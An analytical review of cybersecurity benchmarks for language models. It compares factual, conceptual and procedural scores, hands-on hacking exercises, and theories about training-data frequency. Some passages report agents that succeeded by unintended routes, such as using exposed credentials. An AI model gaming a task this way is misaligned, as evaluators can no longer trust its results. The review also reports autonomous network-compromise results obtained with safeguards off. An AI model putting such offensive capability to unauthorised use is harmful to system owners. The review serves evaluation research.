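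The large share of web and programming questions doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4o's declarative and procedural scores, because those questions raise its procedural score. They make up 4,738 of the 8,004 procedural questions and come from only 12 knowledge points. GPT-4o scored 86.15% on the web and 89.04% on programming, so it must have scored about 73% on the remaining 3,266 procedural questions. Without these two areas, the gap would be about 21 points instead of 13. Leaving out the cloud changes its declarative score by only about 0.2 points.

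The published totals also allow a comparison within the security area, which has questions of all three kinds. GPT-4o failed about 742 of the area's 3,759 questions. It failed only about 157 factual and conceptual questions in the whole test, so at least 585 of its failures in the security area were on procedural questions. If all 157 were in the security area, GPT-4o scored about 88% on the area's factual and conceptual questions and 76% on its procedural ones, a gap of 12 points. If fewer were, the gap is larger. So the choice of areas doesn't explain the gap, although the choice of topics within the security area still might.

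### Whether the questions are simply harder

A more serious problem is that the source texts differ greatly in length. Questions on a typical factual point are written from a description of about 500 words, so they probably cover the main thing to know about the topic. A typical procedural point has 91 questions written from documentation as long as a short book, so many of them may concern settings that few people ever use. A fairer test would compare obscure details from Wireshark's manual with obscure details from the HTTP standard, where even a model that knows all the common status codes might struggle.

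Two results suggest that depth isn't the whole explanation. The conceptual texts are about 20 times as long as the factual ones, but the models scored about the same on both kinds. The longest texts, averaging well over 200,000 words, belong to the web and programming points, where GPT-4o's procedural scores were highest. However, a great deal has been written about popular programming languages, which could make up for the detail of the questions. For specialist tools, where the gap is largest, the sources may well have made the questions harder.

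The instructions to GPT-4-Turbo also differed by kind of knowledge, and they mixed the kind of knowledge with the thinking a question requires, which the revised version of Bloom's taxonomy treats as separate dimensions. Under these instructions, factual questions emphasise memory and recall, conceptual questions emphasise understanding and applying abstract ideas, and procedural questions emphasise the steps for solving a particular problem in a given scenario. A procedural question may therefore require the model to interpret a situation first, while a factual question only requires recall. Some of the gap could come from this extra work rather than from the procedures themselves. Asking models to recall steps without a scenario, and to use facts within one, would help to separate the two effects.

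A human comparison would also help, because if experts also scored 13 points lower on the procedural questions, those questions would probably be harder for everyone. CSEBenchmark appeared at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, whose reviewers noted that it was unclear whether the test approximates the knowledge of human experts. Wang and colleagues agreed that this was important but replied that surveying experts would take too much time and money. The people who checked the questions answered all of them, and their first answers might have given a rough human score for each kind, but the paper reports only the faults they found.

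The age of the source texts may matter as well, since software documentation changes faster than textbooks do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the texts may be newer than a model's training data, but they consider this secondary because a gap in a model's knowledge exists whatever its cause. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model, but less reasonable for someone who wants to know whether procedures are harder for models than facts. A model could fail a question about a new command because its training data is out of date, which is also why it could give an outdated limit on certificate lifetimes.

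### GPT-4-Turbo as author and candidate

GPT-4-Turbo both wrote the questions and took the test, and the reviewers worried that having a single model write the questions could bias them. Wang and colleagues responded with two checks. In the first, human experts traced 500 randomly chosen questions back to the source texts and found a matching passage for every one. This is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo worked from the texts and didn't just ask about things it already knew. In the second, four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, listed the topics in the source texts for three knowledge points. The lists were similar, so GPT-4-Turbo's choice of topics doesn't seem peculiar, although three of the 345 knowledge points is a small sample.

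The results also show little sign of favouritism. GPT-4-Turbo came fourth, with an overall score of 83.86%, and its gap of 13.8 points was similar to those of the other leading models.

Neither check covers the distractors, which strongly affect how hard a multiple-choice question is. GPT-4-Turbo could have made a convincing wrong command by changing one setting in the right one. A false statement of principle may be harder to make convincing, because anyone who knows a little about the subject will notice that it's wrong. If GPT-4-Turbo wrote more convincing distractors for procedural questions, the models would score lower on those questions even if they knew both kinds of material equally well. The human checkers found 216 questions with distractors that were too simple or obvious, and the researchers replaced them, but the paper doesn't give the number of each kind.

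Some doubtful questions also passed the checks. In one factual question, the model has to choose a further measure to secure a system that uses local authentication, in which a computer checks passwords itself instead of relying on a central server. The official answer is SSL, which protects data travelling between machines, and "centralized user management" is marked wrong. Models often chose a wrong option when the options were reordered, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't have a solid grasp of the topic. A human expert might hesitate too, since managing users centrally is a common way to improve security. Flawed factual questions like this one lower the factual score, so they would make the procedural gap look smaller than it is.

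### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published CSEBenchmark scores for models released after January 2025. The GitHub page of NASP THU, the group that released the test, links to the test files but lists no later results. Evidence about the gap in newer models therefore has to come from other tests, which don't use the same three labels.

RedSage-Bench is the closest of them in format. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, describe 30,000 multiple-choice questions, divided equally between knowledge, skills and tools. Language models wrote and filtered these questions too, though people checked only samples. Each model answers a question once, so the scores don't have the magnifying effect of the 20-answer rule. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored as follows:

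| Subject | GPT-5's score (%) |
|---|---|
| General security knowledge | 88.74 |
| Security frameworks | 86.54 |
| Ordinary command-line tools | 90.80 |
| Specialist tools from Kali Linux | 83.14 |

Kali Linux is an operating system that comes with many security tools. GPT-5 did better on ordinary command-line tools than on either kind of knowledge. It did worse only on specialist tools, where it scored 5.6 points lower than on general knowledge. This fits the CSEBenchmark result that models handle everyday commands well and specialist tools badly.

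RedSage-Bench also helps separate the effect of procedural knowledge from the effect of posing scenarios instead of testing recall. Berriche and colleagues had four language models classify questions from the benchmark, and the models classified over 95% as testing knowledge rather than analysis. Its questions about tools and its questions about frameworks therefore probably require a similar mix of recall and analysis. GPT-5 is not generally worse on the procedural questions in this benchmark, but some of the questions about tools may test only facts, such as what a setting does.

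Models do worse when they have to produce an answer themselves. RedSage-Bench also has 240 open questions, and the models that Suryanto and colleagues tested on them gave their weakest answers on tools. In *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026), models wrote complete commands for 5,000 requests covering 1,642 tools. Without hints about which tool to use, no open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) got more than 42% of the commands exactly right. The models included DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.2, both newer than any model in CSEBenchmark's results. They had more trouble with the settings and values in a command than with choosing the tool.

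The 42% score isn't comparable with the 82% that GPT-4o got for choosing among four options. In KaliBench, one wrong setting makes a whole command wrong, and a model that does the job with a different tool gets no credit under exact-match scoring. KaliBench also has no factual or conceptual questions, so it can't show whether the same models would do better on those. *CyberCertBench* (2026) gives some support to the pattern in *CSEBenchmark*, reporting that leading models still fail on exam questions about vendor-specific procedures and also on those about formal industrial standards.

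## Evidence from certification exams, course tasks and security exercises

For *CyberCertBench*, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology gave 45 language models four sets of questions from professional exams. The models scored poorly on questions about one vendor's procedures and on questions about a formal standard. Weakness on procedural questions would explain the first result but not the second.

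### Four sets of exam questions

The largest set has 200 questions and covers the networking and security topics in Cisco's exams. Some are about Cisco's own equipment, which is so widely used that its details are practically general knowledge in the field. The Fortinet NSE set has 141 questions, mostly about configuring and managing the products of Fortinet, a firewall maker. Another 43 questions, mainly about concepts, come from Fortinet's exam on industrial security, meaning the protection of systems that run power grids or waterworks. The last 53 questions are about ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for securing industrial systems.

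The researchers collected the questions from websites where people share exam material, then checked every question and official answer by hand. Some questions have several correct options, and a model got the mark only if it picked all of them and nothing else. To compare the models with people, the researchers used a pass mark of 80%, roughly what exams like Cisco's require.

| Exam set | Questions | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Best of 45 models (%) | 95% margin on the best score (points) |
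|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 200 | 85.5 | 89.5 | 91.5 | ±3.9 |
| Fortinet industrial security | 43 | 88.4 | 76.7 | 88.4 | ±9.6 |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | 53 | 69.8 | 73.6 | 81.1 | ±10.5 |
| Fortinet NSE | 141 | 53.2 | 62.4 | 62.4 | ±8.0 |

The margins in the last column allow for sampling error, since a model might do better or worse on a different 141 questions about Fortinet's products. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The best NSE score was 88 out of 141, or 62.4%, so the standard error is √(0.624 × 0.376/141), or about 4.1 percentage points. The 95% range, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, is about 54% to 70%. The choice of questions therefore can't plausibly explain why no model reached 80%.

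The result on the standard is much less certain. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, passed, with 43 right answers out of 53. One more mistake would have put it at 79.2%. The standard error is 5.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each got 41 right, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 39. These scores are too close to conclude that one model knows the standard and the others don't, especially since the best of 45 scores is usually partly due to luck.

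Testing more models wouldn't narrow these ranges, because all the models answer the same questions. The true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because the questions aren't a random sample. The Karlsruhe researchers note that people tend to share exam questions they found difficult or surprising. A certified engineer might also score below 80% on a collection like that, but no people took the test.

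### What the score on the standard implies

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on the Cisco questions, scored 17.9 points lower on questions about ISA/IEC 62443, a formal standard. The 95% margin on that difference is about 12.5 points, so the drop is probably real, though its size is uncertain. It suggests that procedures are not the models' only weakness. The Karlsruhe researchers think both results are weak because the web contains little text about formal standards or one vendor's configuration details.

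The standard is an imperfect counterexample, however, because some of its 53 questions are close to the procedural ones in CSEBenchmark, which also test facts about procedures. For example, one of the harder questions is about which activities belong to the "assess" phase of a security lifecycle. The answer is a fact about the order of work in a prescribed method.

The two Fortinet sets are better evidence of a procedural gap. GPT-5 scored 35 points lower on the configuration questions than on the conceptual ones, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The same company wrote both exams, so question style probably doesn't explain the difference. But the conceptual exam covers ideas that many textbooks explain, while the configuration exam covers details of a few products. *CyberCertBench* has no set of factual questions about Fortinet's products, such as which features each one has. Such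 a set would help show how much of the 35-point gap comes from procedures.

The Fortinet NSE scores also barely improved between older and newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and much weaker model, got 73 of the 141 questions right, and GPT-5 got 75. On the Cisco questions, the same two models scored 67.0% and 85.5%. GPT-5 may have learned almost nothing more about Fortinet's products. Or outdated official answers may have survived the check and now count against models with newer knowledge, since Fortinet changes its software and the question websites may not keep up.

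To find out what makes a question hard, the researchers also divided each exam into easy, medium and hard thirds according to the models' results, and had GPT-5 describe each third. It described easy questions as recall of a single fact, medium ones as applying a principle to a situation, and hard ones as requiring a vendor's exact commands or a standard's exact terms. These plausible descriptions are weak evidence about why models fail, because a model that used them to sort questions it hadn't seen averaged only 39% on a measure where random guessing earns 33%.

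### Course tasks at six levels

Siddiq and colleagues sorted their tasks by the six operations in Bloom's revised taxonomy and called the test BASKET. For the "remember" level, they used 266 multiple-choice questions from websites and online courses, which they reworded in case the models had seen the originals.

The next three levels each use questions from a university course and the same 100 short Python programs, all of which contain a security flaw. For understanding, the model has to identify the flaw; for applying, it has to explain how someone could exploit the flaw; and for analyzing, it has to repair the program and justify the repair.

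For "evaluate", the models wrote a threat report on each of 26 small web applications, covering what needs protection, what could go wrong and how serious it would be. For "create", they did 12 tasks from five projects in a graduate course that one of the researchers teaches.

The table shows three of the five models. The two older ones ran at the lower of two randomness settings. The "create" scores are totals over the five projects.

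| Level | Material | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-4o-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 124 website and 142 online-course questions | 84% and 88% | 73% and 89% | 74% and 77% |
| Understand | 39 course questions | 4.51 out of 5 | 4.62 | 4.67 |
| Apply | 15 course questions | 4.73 out of 5 | 4.80 | 3.93 |
| Analyze | 14 course questions | 4.71 out of 5 | 4.36 | 4.28 |
| Evaluate | 26 threat reports | 92.8 out of 100 | 81.0 | 48.6 |
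| Create | 12 project tasks | 43.5 out of 50 | 39.0 | 27.5 |

Siddiq and colleagues report a sharp overall drop at the highest levels. Llama shows this drop, but GPT-5-Mini, the newest of the five models, hardly declines. GPT-5-Mini earned a higher share of the available marks for its threat reports than for its multiple-choice answers.

Part of the difference between the models may come from the set-up. Above the "remember" level, the researchers capped each answer at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 3,000 words, except GPT-5-Mini's, which they couldn't cap. A full threat report can easily be longer than this limit.

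The scores at the top are also based on very few tasks. On the fourth project, Llama earned 1 mark out of 10 at the low randomness setting and all 10 at the high one. GPT-4o-Mini went from 3 to 8.25 on the first project. With only five projects, such large changes make it hard to say whether a model is better at creating than at evaluating.

Human graders marked everything above the "remember" level, and they often disagreed. When two of them marked the same sample of course answers, their Cohen's kappa was 0.41, and for the Python programs it was 0.42. On this scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A senior researcher then settled the differences, and the graders divided up the remaining answers.

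Even with precise measurements, a decline in performance by level wouldn't be a procedural gap, because each level in BASKET mixes the kinds of knowledge. A threat report, for example, draws on facts about the application, ideas about what attackers want, and a method for rating threats. Some failures at the upper levels were conceptual. In threat reports, models presented HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a server, as a defence against malicious scripts inside the web page. This mistake is about what encryption protects, so better knowledge of how to write a threat report wouldn't correct it.

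The 100 Python programs allow a fairer comparison than the full set of levels because every task uses the same programs. When told that a program contained a flaw, GPT-5-Mini averaged 4.90 for naming the flaw and 4.37 for repairing it. When it wasn't told, it averaged 4.08 and 4.09. Repair scored lower only in the first case, which suggests that knowing what is wrong isn't reliably easier than knowing how to fix it. But the graders used a different marking scheme for each task, so a 4 for naming a flaw may not mean the same as a 4 for repairing one.

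### Knowledge tests beside hands-on exercises

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) combined existing multiple-choice tests and several kinds of hands-on exercise to compare models' written knowledge with their performance in a computer environment. They concluded that models score 70% to 89% on knowledge but only 20% to 50% on execution.

All the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes two of the tested models, alias0 and alias1, and the agent software that ran many of the exercises. This conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust the rankings of alias1 against its competitors. It matters less for the contrast between knowledge and execution, which also appears in other companies' models, though Alias Robotics sells agents for hands-on security work and so benefits from the message that knowledge tests aren't enough.

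The detailed scores are less tidy than the summary. A dash means that the researchers published no score.

| Test | GPT-5 (%) | alias1 (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, general security questions | 87 | 89 | 88 | – |
| SecEval, questions from nine security areas | 70 | 72 | 71 | – |
| CTIBench, questions about threats | 73 | 73 | 67 | – |
| CTIBench, reasoning about threats | 61 | 74 | 63 | – |
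| Base, 23 easier capture-the-flag exercises | 58 | 67 | 45 | 75 |
| Cybench, 35 harder capture-the-flag exercises | 28 | 31 | 10 | 46 |
| Practice networks | 60 | 50 | – | 50 |

The two ranges of scores overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% of the easier exercises, more than GPT-5 scored on three of the four knowledge tests. GPT-5 did about as well on the practice networks as on reasoning about threats. The model with the best capture-the-flag scores has no knowledge scores, so its gap is unknown.

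The size of the gap between written and hands-on scores depends heavily on which exercises the researchers chose. They grade exercises on five levels, from school student to elite specialist. A set of only the easiest exercises would produce much higher hands-on scores than a set of only the hardest, even though the models' knowledge would be the same. Written scores also depend on the choice of test. All five models that took CyberMetric scored between 87% and 89%, but none of them scored above 78% on SecEval.

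The low success rates of 20% to 40% quoted for the attack-and-defence contests are win rates, not shares of tasks solved. In these contests, teams of agents protect their own systems while attacking the other side's. Only one side can win a match, so the average win rate can't exceed 50% however capable the models become. Ties lower it further, and 40% to 50% of the matches were ties.

Another low score comes from robot security exercises, where alias1 solved 6 of 27 (22%, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points). No other model was tested on them.

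In a more reliable comparison from CAIBench, Qwen3-32B scored within a point of GPT-5 on CyberMetric and on SecEval, but solved 10% of the Cybench exercises against GPT-5's 28%. So two models can get similar scores on written tests but differ greatly on practical exercises. The exercises require something that these written tests don't measure, which could be procedural knowledge, persistence, or skill at recovering from errors.

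### Hands-on scores in 2026

CAIBench's contrast is already out of date for leading models, at least on Cybench. In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report released with it, reports that the model solved all 35 Cybench exercises that Anthropic ran, so it can't score higher on any knowledge test. About six months earlier, the best model in CAIBench had scored 46%. The improvement doesn't come only from the model, because the agent software differed and the two sets of 35 exercises may not be identical.

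In spring 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute had its own set of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Even at this level, the scores are roughly similar to the knowledge scores in CAIBench.

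The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a long series of steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Another range simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it at that time.

Results on longer exercises changed quickly after that. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on the institute's hardest range so far, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost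 $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

If the 12 runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them, so the result on this network wasn't a fluke. But more runs on the same network can't show how the model would do on others. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, so refusals didn't lower the score. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out two other limits: no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

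Other hands-on tests still produce low scores. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists figures that OpenAI published in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra:

| Hands-on test | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100.0 |
| ExploitBench, items from June to August 2026 | 39.0 |
| ExploitGym | 42.4 |
| SRE-Bench, first attempt | 88.0 |
| SRE-Bench, within four attempts | 99.2 |

The same model scored 100% on one version of ExploitBench and 39% on newer items. The newer items may be harder, or text about the older ones in the model's training data may have helped it. Depending on which score they cite, someone could argue that the gap between knowledge and execution has closed or that it is as wide as ever.

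SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, shows how much the scoring rule matters. GPT-6 Astra fails 12% of the tasks with one attempt and less than 1% with four. CSEBenchmark gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly 20 times in a row. If factual questions were scored by one of these rules and procedural questions by the other, a model would appear better at one kind even if it were equally reliable at both.

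Two assessments of GPT-6 Astra disagree slightly about how capable it is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places it at the company's highest level of cyber capability, which covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside evaluator Irregular, agrees that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. The disagreement may be mostly about definitions, since a system can be well protected without being fully hardened.

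The claim that models have a lot of security knowledge but can't apply much of it no longer fits the strongest models. The narrower claim that a model does worse on procedures than on facts of equal difficulty might still be true. The newer hands-on scores don't show whether it is, because they were published without the same models' scores on matched written questions. It would help if laboratories published both.

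### Agents that name the right approach and still fail

A total score doesn't show why an agent failed. Several studies from 2026 therefore examined the agents' traces, the records of what they wrote and did.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) analyses 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five systems, and distinguishes two kinds of failure. (Penetration testing is attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.) In a "capability gap", the agent describes the right approach but writes a malformed command or uses a tool incorrectly. In a "complexity barrier", the agent has used the necessary tools successfully earlier in the run but fails at the larger task. For example, it may commit to one approach too early, or complete each stage but fail to connect them.

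Only the first kind of failure looks like a procedural gap. An agent that knows which tool it needs but gets the command wrong is like an administrator who knows that a certificate needs renewing but doesn't know Certbot's settings. This kind also includes cases where the tool wasn't installed, so not every case is procedural. In the second kind, the agent may know how to do every step.

Underhill (2026), in *BSides 2026*, describes a study of 54 web applications in which Tarun Koyalwar found similar failures. Models often identified the right weakness and the right approach but failed to finish. Some sent malformed requests, and others kept contacting the wrong machine although they had identified the right one earlier in the session. The second mistake has little to do with knowledge of any kind, since the agent had already written down which machine was right and didn't use that information.

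Despite these failures, the models did well. Together, the open-weight models succeeded on 52 of the 54 applications and the closed models on 48, counting an application as solved if any model in the group solved it. Underhill doesn't report what share of the failed runs began with the right idea, which is the number that would matter most here.

Koyalwar's traces also show the opposite problem, where some agents succeeded by an unintended route, such as using credentials that the testers had left exposed. The scoring still counted this as a success, so the result alone doesn't prove that the agent had the skill. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes a way to check this on a larger scale. It runs six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 capture-the-flag exercises, and uses two models to read the traces and decide how each agent obtained the hidden string.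 One of these judges is Claude Opus 4.8, which is also being tested, so including a second judge from another developer is a sensible precaution.

An agent may write down the right approach in its trace as one of several guesses, or because it sounds likely. Underhill reports that models often guessed a weakness from the way an application behaved, and were frequently right. A correct guess followed by a failure doesn't prove that the agent knew what to do and couldn't do it, and reading more traces won't fix this problem. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) uses a stricter design. When an agent fails to identify the problem, the testers supply the correct identification and let it continue, so every agent starts the second phase with the same information.

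In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had improved at finding software flaws but remained substantially behind another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, at exploiting them. Finding and exploiting flaws are both practical skills, so this result does not clearly show a gap between factual and procedural ability.

In defensive work, *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) studies agents that receive a written procedure, called a skill, for finding flaws in Linux's core software. The study attributes some failures to gaps in the procedures and others to the way the agents carried them out, which suggests that missing instructions are not the whole problem. The agents' mistakes ranged from gathering too little evidence to failing to report what they had found. A language model first labelled the failures, and people confirmed 80.5% of its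 labels, so the categories are reasonable but not precise.

### Searching logs for an attack

The exercises with the highest scores are mostly attacks, but reading logs is closer to an administrator's daily work. Simbian, a company that sells AI agents to security teams, tested 11 models on log reading in its Cyber Defense Benchmark, which Jacobs describes in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*. Each model searched real logs from Windows computers for traces of an attack. The testers randomized the computers' names and addresses so that a model couldn't rely on having seen the logs in training.

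None of the 11 models passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding on average 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker activity. Its results for individual types ranged from 25% to 63%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found around 2%, although GPT-5 had answered 87% of the CyberMetric questions correctly.

Jacobs gives a reason for the 2% other than a large gap between factual knowledge and practical skill. The weaker models often stopped early because they had concluded that the job was done. In an attack exercise, the agent can confirm success by finding a hidden string or gaining access to the target. Logs contain no such signal, and the agent has no count of the suspicious events to find. A model capable of searching a log could still score 2% if it stopped after the first few events.

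The results for Google's models fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 found about three times as much as Gemini 3 Flash, at roughly 100 times the cost. If the threefold ratio also holds for average scores, Gemini 3 Flash found around 15%, several times as much as the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cheaper model is unlikely to know more about log analysis.

Simbian concludes that a model needs surrounding software that supplies information about the organisation and keeps the investigation going. The company sells roughly that kind of software, but its explanation is easy to test. A tester could give GPT-5 the same logs and make it continue until it has examined all of them. If its score stays near 2%, early stopping isn't the reason for the low score. The test should include newer models, because Anthropic has released several versions of Opus since 4.6, and on the institute's hardest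 range, models went from failing every attempt to succeeding in every completed run within a single generation.

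## Rare procedures leave little trace in training text

Models may do worse on procedures simply because they have read less about them. Wang and colleagues suggest this explanation for the weak spots in CSEBenchmark, and *CyberCertBench* suggests it for the poor Fortinet scores. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. A model recalls something better if its training text mentions it often and in varied wording.
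2. Many people write about security facts and concepts, in textbooks, news articles and forum answers.
3. Few people write down the steps for a specialised tool.
4. So models recall those steps worse than they recall facts and concepts.

If rarity in training text explains the whole gap, a model should do just as badly on equally rare facts as it does on rare procedures. There is good evidence for the first premise. The second and third are plausible, but neither group of researchers measured them. Wang and colleagues infer from the scores that specialist tools are rare in training text. *CyberCertBench* cites a literature review about combining office and industrial technology, which is unlikely to have measured how often anything appears in a model's training data.

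### How frequency affects recall

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

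Rare questions might also be harder for some other reason, so the researchers checked in two ways. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models. But they had the relevant text in front of them, so this only shows that the rare questions weren't harder to understand. For the second, better check, the researchers deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text, and retrained a smaller model. It did much worse than its original version on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. Both versions did badly on questions that had few. Frequency therefore seems to be a cause of good recall and not just a sign of an easy question.

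Newer models show the same pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, this formula fitted the results best:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Making the model ten times larger adds 1.48 inside the brackets. A topic would need about 1,650 times as many works (10 to the power 1.48/0.46) to produce the same improvement. Even very large models do worse on obscure topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

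The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores. It is only a correlation, and *S* is a stand-in for the training text, which the researchers couldn't see. Smith and colleagues say nobody has tested whether the relationship holds for procedural knowledge.

How often a particular fact appears in the training text doesn't determine whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through a model's training and found that the model learned some that had appeared no more than ten times and forgot some that had appeared over a thousand times. In CSEBenchmark, Llama-3.1-8B answered every question correctly about tcpdump, a program that records network traffic, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did badly on them, even though the two models presumably learned from much the same text.

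### Why varied wording matters

A model can store a sentence without being able to use the information in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small models on their biographies. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of them, such as where they were born, and tested the models on the other half. A companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports that the model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly when it had seen one biography per person, and 96.6% when it had seen five differently worded versions, each with its sentences in a random order.

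Allen-Zhu and Li looked inside the models to find out why. A model trained on only one version of each biography spread each detail over all the words of the text, so it could reproduce the biography but couldn't recall a birthplace from a name. A model trained on several versions linked the birthplace to the name. This makes sense because the different versions share the name, and a question also contains it.

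A Certbot setting that appears only in the manual and exact copies of it may be in the same position as the single biography. The model might complete the manual's sentence perfectly but fail to mention the setting when an administrator asks why visitors are getting an old certificate.

More repetition doesn't seem to fix this. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on many more repetitions of a statement could recall and paraphrase it, but they didn't consistently get better at applying it. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) reports a similar result in tiny models trained on artificial data. In some set-ups, a model trained on each fact in very few contexts never learned to recall it in new ones, however long the training lasted. But more varied contexts slowed early learning, so a moderate amount of variety worked best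 when training was short.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that when the training text included several biographies of some people, the model also answered better about people who had only one. Similarly, perhaps a model that has read a lot about common commands learns more from an obscure tool's manual, especially if the manual is laid out like those for the common commands.

The kind of variety matters too. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued training existing models on 36 new research papers, legal opinions and medical cases. With the total amount of text held constant, some models were trained on repeated originals, some on originals and paraphrases, and others on blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about the same material. In the experiment closest to ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter model started at 34.3%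 on multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents. It reached 37.2% with repeated originals, 37.5% with paraphrases added, and 42.3% with only the blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages.

But the last version of the model was worse than the others at predicting the exact words that completed a statement from the original. This matters far more for commands than for most facts, because a nearly correct setting usually doesn't work. Blog posts about Certbot may therefore help a model recognise the right command more than write it. This is an extrapolation, since none of the 36 documents was a software manual.

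*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found in its main comparison that the frequency of a person or thing under all its names predicted accuracy better than the frequency of one particular name. Texts that call the same city by different names can therefore reinforce one another. A command setting usually has one correct spelling, so it benefits less from this effect.

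### Knowledge that is stored but hard to recall

Rare facts may leave more than a "little trace" behind. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they either had it continue the original passage from just before the answer or asked about the fact right after the passage. They then asked ordinary questions without the passage.

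Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited ones. But without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Reasoning before answering narrowed this gap from about 21 points to 12.5, although the questions didn't require any working out. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mostly helps the model find what it has already stored.

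This doesn't show that models have also stored the steps for rare tools. Developers tend to give Wikipedia a prominent place in training text. Even its least visited pages may also have many copies elsewhere, while the manual for a forensics program may not.

Multiple-choice results are also some evidence that the problem with rare tools goes beyond recall. Models in the Wikipedia study had trouble producing the answer when a question reversed the order of a fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band played it. When they could choose from a list, reversed questions were no harder than ordinary ones. If poor recall were the only problem with procedures, the options in CSEBenchmark should have removed much of the gap, but GPT-4o still had a gap of 13 points. However, very similar wrong options could account for the remaining gap,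 and a reversed question may not be a good model of a rare one.

### Tracing answers to training documents

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models are good at picking up procedures from scattered text, which seems to contradict the whole argument. The researchers examined which training documents two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, rely on when they recall facts and when they do simple mathematics. Each model got 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

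The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the effect with a formula:

influence of document *x* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ)

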